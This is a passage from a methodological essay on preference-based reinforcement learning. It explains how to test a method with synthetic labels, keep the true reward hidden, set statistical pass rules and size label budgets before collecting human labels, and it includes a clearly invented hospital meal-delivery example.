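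The risk should be smaller when the methods differ in some other way. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose SDP, a method for training the reward network before any labelling. SDP records random behaviour, assigns the lowest possible reward to every step and trains the network on the result. They added it to four existing preference learners, including PEBBLE, on nine simulated robot tasks. With synthetic labels, SDP significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of learner and task and never made it significantly worse.

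The researchers then recruited 16 people to compare PEBBLE with and without SDP. Seven of them labelled a pendulum task and 12 labelled a task called Cartpole, with 40 or 48 preferences per run. PEBBLE did significantly better with SDP on both tasks, in either final performance or speed of learning. On Cartpole, PEBBLE with SDP also performed about as well with human labels as with the program's labels. This supports the claim that methods rank the same under synthetic and human labels. However, two methods would come out in the same order half the time by chance, and the researchers chose tasks that need few labels.

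*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) introduces DPPO, which learns a policy from preferences without first fitting a reward. DPPO had the best average performance with both human and synthetic labels. A competing method, which combines a learned reward with the CQL algorithm, did much worse with synthetic labels than with human ones, so a team that tested it only on synthetic labels might have underestimated and rejected it. The paper warns against treating synthetic and human labels as interchangeable.

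Shin and colleagues report that choosing pairs by disagreement worked best in their simulations and in their study with six people. With people, however, random pairs scored almost the same, and such a small difference is not evidence for or against the simulated result holding with human labels. AlpacaFarm provides stronger evidence because its simulated and human rankings of language models matched closely, but it compared only a few methods that learn from preferences.

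Comparisons that use human labellers also need protection against bias, since a labeller who knows which method produced a clip may favour it. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues trained their method and PEBBLE at the same time for each of five labellers, and shuffled the two sets of clips together whenever both programs needed labels, so the labeller could not tell which method a pair came from. The software then returned each answer to the right program.

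Few studies collect this kind of evidence. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Of the studies with human participants, only 41% included non-experts.

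## How to design the test and decide whether to collect human labels

A gate is a test whose pass rule the team sets in advance, and the team collects human labels only if the method passes. Research on preference learning seems to have no accepted standard for such gates, although a standards body may have published guidance that researchers do not cite. The closest published work provides only parts of a gate. Freire and colleagues provide suitable diagnostic tasks but set no passing score. *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a public code project, rebuilds Christiano and colleagues' method in stages. Its developer first used synthetic labels to train an agent to move a dot to the middle of a square, then to train one to play Pong. The developer collected human labels only after these two stages, for the racing game Enduro.

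The individual runs in a protocol can come from studies like these. The order of the runs, the diagnosis of each failure and the pass rule proposed below are inferences from published work, and no study seems to have tested them together.

### Five runs in order

The first run is the easiest for the method, and each later run makes one change, so a new failure points to the latest change.

| Run | Likely fault if it fails | Next check | Basis |
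|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train on the ground-truth reward | Optimiser, environment or training time | Try a standard implementation | Published practice |
| 2. Learn from abundant clean labels | Reward fit, or the code that passes the reward to the optimiser | Send the true reward through the same code | Published, except for the use of exact probabilities |
| 3. Cut the pairs to the planned number | Pairs that miss what matters | Choose the pairs differently, then add more | Published practice |
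| 4. Add noise | Too few labels for the noise | Label the same pairs repeatedly | Published practice |
| 5. Change the preference generator | The learner's preference model | Give the learner the matching model | Published practice |

The first run should use the same optimiser, environment and training time as the human study. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, the developer's account of the code project, advises first checking how easily a baseline algorithm learns the task. It also advises against writing one's own reinforcement learning algorithm, because it would then be unclear whether a failure came from that algorithm or from the rest of the system. Even a standard algorithm can fall short. Freire and colleagues' comparison algorithm did not reach expert level with every seed on a list-sorting task, so the labels may not explain all of a preference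 learner's shortfall there.

Noiseless labels are clean enough for the second run unless the optimal policy depends on the sizes of reward differences, as it does with gambles or a KL penalty. In those cases, the generator can give the learner the exact Bradley–Terry probability for each pair. For C against B in the three-action example, μ would be 0.731 for C and 0.269 for B, as if someone had labelled the pair an unlimited number of times. The cross-entropy loss accepts these values without change.

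If the second run fails although the learned reward predicts the labels well, the fault may lie between the reward network and the optimiser. The developer of the code project lost a couple of months to such a fault. The reward network's accuracy looked fine, but the program did not normalise rewards and images properly. A quick check is to replace the network's output with the ground-truth reward and leave all the later processing in place. If training still fails, the fault is in that processing. The developer later corrected an error in how the network handled the two clips in a pair, and training stopped working, although accuracy did not change. A team should therefore repeat the runs after any change to the code, even a correction.

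The third run keeps the exact probabilities but limits the learner to as many pairs as the team can afford, so a failure cannot come from label noise. The fourth run replaces the probabilities with a single random label per pair and then adds mistakes. The team should set the amount of noise beforehand, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did when they fixed the average probability of a correct label at 0.9. If this run fails, the generator can label the same pairs ten times each. If the learner then succeeds, that would mean the pairs are adequate but the budget is too small for the noise.

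In the fifth run, the natural first change is to generate labels from regret instead of summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that regret labels better indicate how a method would do with people, whose choices fit regret more closely. But the paper compares full trajectories instead of short segments, which makes it harder for the learner to identify which steps mattered. A team that copied this design would change the labeling rule and the segment length at once, so it should first repeat the fourth run with full trajectories and summed reward.

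### What the test should copy from the human study

The test should reproduce every feature of the planned study that affects what the learner receives. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which proposes a method that builds on a rough reward specified beforehand, describes a human study that a program could copy closely. Five volunteers gave 400 labels on a task where a robot arm opens a window. They answered 20 questions every 10,000 training steps for the first 200,000 steps, and the researchers asked them to avoid ties. The program would give 20 labels on the same schedule and never record a tie. It would also use the study's segment length and its rule for choosing pairs.

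Other interfaces need a different generator. In the code project, a person can pick the left clip, the right clip or "equal", or skip two clips that are impossible to compare, so the generator needs a threshold for ties and a rule for skipping. One setting in the project's software replaces the person with a program without changing the rest of the code. This is good practice, because a test that used separate code for synthetic labels could pass even if the code for human labels had a bug.

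The team should also slow the program down to a human pace of about seven seconds per label, since collecting 500 human labels took about an hour. The code project's policy can keep training while a person decides. A program that answered at once would supply many more labels per training step, so its learned reward would keep up with the policy better than one trained on human labels.

The number of labellers also has to match the planned human study. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) ran its main experiments on noiseless labels from a single synthetic labeller, with 12 seeds. It also ran a separate test with crowd-sourced human labels, and suggests that these labels may mix several distinct preferences, which could be hard for its algorithms to capture. A team that plans to use 30 labellers should include a generator that simulates several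 kinds of labeller.

The ground-truth rewards should resemble goals that people might plausibly have. In *Externally Provided Rewards Increase Internal Preference*, Zhu, Katahira and colleagues (2024) simulated choices with learning rates from 0.010 to at least 0.577 and reported strong agreement between true and recovered parameters, with every correlation above 0.664. But their participants' estimated learning rates all fell between 0.064 and 0.078, and a high correlation over a wide range is weak evidence that a method can distinguish values that close together. Similarly, a preference learner may distinguish a reward for speed from a reward for safety but not two plausible balances between them.

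Including rewards with opposite solutions also helps reveal a method's biases. On Freire and colleagues' EarlyTerm tasks, two implementations of a method that learns from demonstrations matched the expert when the agent should keep going, but did worse than random when it should stop. A third implementation had the opposite bias, so each would have passed a test that used only the task suited to its bias.

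### Keeping the reward hidden

The learner should receive only the labels from the generator. Dong and colleagues state this rule for their experiments, in which the generator only creates data and the agent has no access to it during training or later use. The learner should not be given the reward, and it should not be given the noise level or the known policy unless the team will also know them in the human study.

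Even if the code hides the reward from the learner, the team can leak it by using it to choose settings. Suppose the team tries five learning rates, which give policies with normalised returns of 0.95, 0.92, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, and keeps the best. With human labels, it could not calculate these returns. If it had to choose by the loss on held-out labels, and the third setting had the lowest loss, its method would score 0.70 instead of 0.95.

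This leak is common in research on learning from demonstrations. According to *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot and colleagues, 2021), most of that research assumes that the true reward is available for choosing settings, although anyone who had it could train on it directly. Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and found that substitutes for the reward often led to good enough settings. This result may not carry over to preference learning, where accuracy on held-out labels can be a poor guide to the policy. To check a substitute in a synthetic test, the team can choose settings by a rule that is also usable with human labels, then measure how much true return is lost compared with choosing them by the true reward. Alternatively, it can tune on one set of ground-truth rewards, freeze the settings and run the gate on another.

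Stopping training when the true return peaks, discarding pairs whose true rewards are close, and dropping the seeds that failed all leak information about the true reward into the experiment. To guard against these leaks, one person can write the rewards and another can tune the learner without seeing the scores.

The known reward can leak into human labels too. In the window-opening study, volunteers saw each segment's total reward on screen as a rough reference. Their labels were probably closer to synthetic ones than labels from people who saw only the clips would be, so the result is weaker evidence about studies that have no reward to display.

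### Fixing the pass rule

For a single run, the team can require a normalised return of at least 0.9, which Knox and colleagues count as near optimal. This threshold is only a convention, and it should be higher if a policy at 0.9 would still do serious damage in use. If the team cannot compute the optimum, it can normalise returns so that the average score of the true-reward policies equals 1.

The average score should also beat the null-reward control's score by a set amount, since Shin and colleagues found tasks on which training with zero or constant rewards worked as well as training with the true reward. If the required gap is 0.5, a learner that scores 0.9 passes when the control scores 0.2 and fails when the control scores 0.6. In the second case, the learner may be sound, but the team needs a different task to test it.

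One successful run proves little. When the developer of the code project repeated a run that had worked on the dot task, the same settings succeeded only one time in three. The number of runs determines how much a clean record is worth. If a method passes in a fraction p of all possible runs, then n independent runs all pass with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this probability is 0.05:

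p_low = 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 passes out of 20, the bound is 0.86. A bound of 0.95 needs 59 passes out of 59. The table also gives the chance that a good method satisfies each rule. Where the rule allows a failure, the bound is for a method that only just passes.

| Passes required | Lower bound on the pass rate | Chance of success if the true rate is 95% | Chance of success if the true rate is 99% |
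|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 | 77% | 95% |
| 19 of 20 | 0.78 | 74% | 98% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 | 36% | 82% |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 | 5% | 55% |
| 92 of 93 | 0.95 | 5% | 76% |

If a method works 95% of the time, requiring 20 successes in 20 trials would reject it almost two times out of three. A team that would be happy with such a method should allow one or two failures and accept a lower bound on the success rate.

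Computing time limits the number of runs. A Pong run in the code project took about 13 hours on a 16-core machine, so 59 runs would take about 32 days on that machine. A run of the dot task took about an hour. It makes sense to do many runs on a small task and fewer on a large one.

The bound applies only to the kinds of variation included in the runs. Running twenty seeds with one ground-truth reward shows how much results vary with randomness in training, but not whether the method works for other rewards. Each run should therefore use its own seed and its own reward, drawn from the range of plausible rewards.

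Counting passes needs fewer runs than estimating averages precisely. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that 95% bootstrap confidence intervals, which are calculated by resampling the results, are untrustworthy with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. It estimates that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. The bound for counted passes is exact for any number of independent runs, but it ignores how far each run was from the threshold.

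A gate also does not rank methods. Random seeds alone can make one algorithm look like two, as Flowers Team's *How Many Random Seeds* points out. For a comparison of methods, the team needs to work out how many seeds would reveal a difference of the size it cares about, which is the subject of Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*

### Sizing the label budget

For a single pair, a formula gives a first estimate of the number of labels. If labellers favour one option with probability p, the reward difference is log[p/(1 − p)], and with n labels its standard error is roughly

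SE = 1 / √( n p (1 − p) )

For B and C in the three-action example, the reward difference is 1 and p is 0.731. With 20 labels, the standard error is about 0.50, so a 95% interval runs from about 0 to 2. With 200 labels, the standard error is about 0.16 and the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

Finding which of the two actions is better takes much less data. With 20 labels, the worse action wins a majority less than 1% of the time. A team whose optimal policy depends only on which action is better can therefore plan for far fewer labels than one that uses a KL penalty.

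When one response almost always wins, measuring the size of the reward difference takes many more labels. If the rewards differ by 5, p is 0.993, and the learner needs about 600 labels to reach the standard error of 0.50 that 20 labels gave before. Labeling errors also increase the number needed. If the generator reverses 10% of the labels for B and C, the learner needs about 72% more of them for the same precision, even when it knows the error rate.

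When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner can combine labels from different pairs. Let x be the difference in one feature between the two segments of a pair. If the other weights are known, the standard error of this feature's weight is roughly

SE = 1 / √( Σ p (1 − p) x² )

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, but a pair adds nothing to it if both segments have the same amount of the feature. A budget of 1,000 labels may therefore include only 100 that give information about a rare event.

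Neural networks have no such simple formula, so the team has to measure the effect of the label budget by simulation. It can run the method with a quarter, a half, all and twice the planned number of labels. If doubling the labels still improves the policy a lot, the planned number leaves little margin for errors in the human labels.

*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts, 2022), a study of people's ability to judge their own decisions, illustrates why the simulation should use the planned number of labels. The researchers simulated data from a six-parameter model, using values fitted to real participants. With 25,000 trials per participant, every parameter's true and recovered values correlated above 0.97. With 200 trials, the number in their smallest experiment, five of the correlations were above 0.98, but the sixth fell to 0.85. That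 correlation was for the parameter the study was about, which describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The average of the six would still have been about 0.96, so a preference-learning team should separately check the part of the reward on which its decision depends.

If the human data will also be used to choose between preference models, the team should simulate that choice too, because the same number of labels can be enough to distinguish some models but not others. Zhu and colleagues generated data from each of four models and fitted all four to each dataset. The model that had generated the data always fitted best, but in one comparison the evidence favoured it by less than 3 to 1, while in every other comparison the ratio was above 50 to 1.

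### An invented study, from first run to decision

The following study and its results are invented. A hospital team wants a robot to deliver meals. The team plans to pay 30 staff members for a total of 600 labels, each choosing the better of two five-second clips, with no option to declare a tie. The ground-truth reward is a weighted sum of delays, collisions and spilled food. The simulated building is small enough for exact planning.

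A colleague draws 20 sets of weights and hides them from the person who tunes the learner. The team's written rule requires at least 19 of the 20 runs to score 0.9 or more with noisy labels, including 10% mistakes, and the average to beat the null-reward control by at least 0.5. The control scores 0.2.

| Run | Passes, first attempt | Passes, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
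| Exact probabilities, 50,000 pairs | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Exact probabilities, 600 pairs | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One random label per pair | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The same with 10% mistakes | Not run | 19 of 20 |

On the first attempt, the method fails as soon as the labels become random. In some failed runs, the weight on spills is too low, and the robot rushes through crowded corridors and spills food. In others, the weight is too high, and the robot makes long detours to avoid spills that hardly matter. Errors in both directions suggest imprecision rather than a consistent bias.

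The team labels the same 600 pairs ten times each, and all 20 runs pass. The pairs therefore contain the necessary information, but one label per pair is too few because only 24 of the 600 pairs have a spill in only one clip. If the preference probability in those 24 pairs is about 0.731, the standard error of the spill weight with one label each is 0.46, nearly half of a true weight of 1.

Ten times as many human labels would cost too much. The team instead selects the pairs so that 150 of them have a spill in just one clip, which lowers the standard error to 0.18. The selection depends on visible spills, not the hidden reward, so it will work in the human study too. The colleague then draws 20 new sets of weights, because reusing the old ones might only show that the new selection suits those particular rewards.

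The second attempt satisfies the rule, and its average score of 0.95 is 0.75 above the control's. Nineteen passes out of 20 give a lower bound of 0.78 on the pass rate, but confidence in that bound is somewhat less than 95% because this was a second attempt.

Next, the team changes the generator. With labels based on regret, 19 of 20 runs pass. With labels that give most weight to the end of each clip, only nine do, because an early spill barely affects the label. The team cannot tell from simulation whether the staff judge clips this way. It decides to collect human labels, starting with 100 of the 600. Forty of them cover 20 pairs, each shown once with the spill early in the clip and once with it late. This pilot can reveal only a large effect, which is the kind that would ruin the study. If the answers differ clearly between the two versions, the team will shorten the clips before it collects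 the other 500 labels.

### What a gate costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. The code project took about eight months instead of the expected three, and used roughly $850 of computing. Getting the method to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version. Most of that time went on debugging, which the project would have needed anyway. But collecting the first 500 human labels took only an hour, less than a single synthetic run of Pong. When labels can be collected that quickly and the code already works, a long round of synthetic tests is hard to justify, and the first two runs may be enough.

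A second cost is rejecting a method that would have worked with people. Besides the bad luck in the pass-rule table, this can happen because people supply information that the generator leaves out, as they did on Enduro. The costs can be weighed roughly. Let b be the probability that the method is faulty, d the probability that the gate catches a faulty method, and f the probability that it rejects a sound one. The gate saves money on average if

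b × d × (cost of wasted labels) > (cost of the gate) + (1 − b) × f × (cost of a false rejection)

Suppose the labels cost $3,000, the gate costs $200, b is 0.3, d is 0.8 and f is 0.26. The gate then pays for itself if a false rejection costs less than about $2,900. A team can keep that cost down by investigating a failure or running a small human pilot instead of immediately abandoning the method.

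Repeated attempts make a weak method more likely to pass by luck, and this problem is the hardest to notice. A method with a true pass rate of 78% has about a 5% chance of passing at least 19 of 20 runs. If the team makes ten attempts with changes that do nothing, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 40%, even with fresh rewards each time. Reusing the same rewards increases the risk, because the changes can fit the method to those rewards. Freire and colleagues judged their three repairs on the tasks that had revealed the fault. That is reasonable for finding a cause, but the test that decides whether to collect human labels needs rewards that played no part in the repair.

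*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that common practice in the field produces weak statistical evidence, and it covers experimenter bias among other problems. A team can limit this bias by recording every attempt and deciding beforehand how many it will allow. If it allows five, it can require 20 passes out of 20 instead of 19. The 78% method then has less than a 1% chance of passing on each attempt and about a 4% chance of passing at least once in five. The stricter rule also rejects more sound methods, so a team that expects to need many attempts should debug on separate rewards and run the gate only on the version it intends to use.
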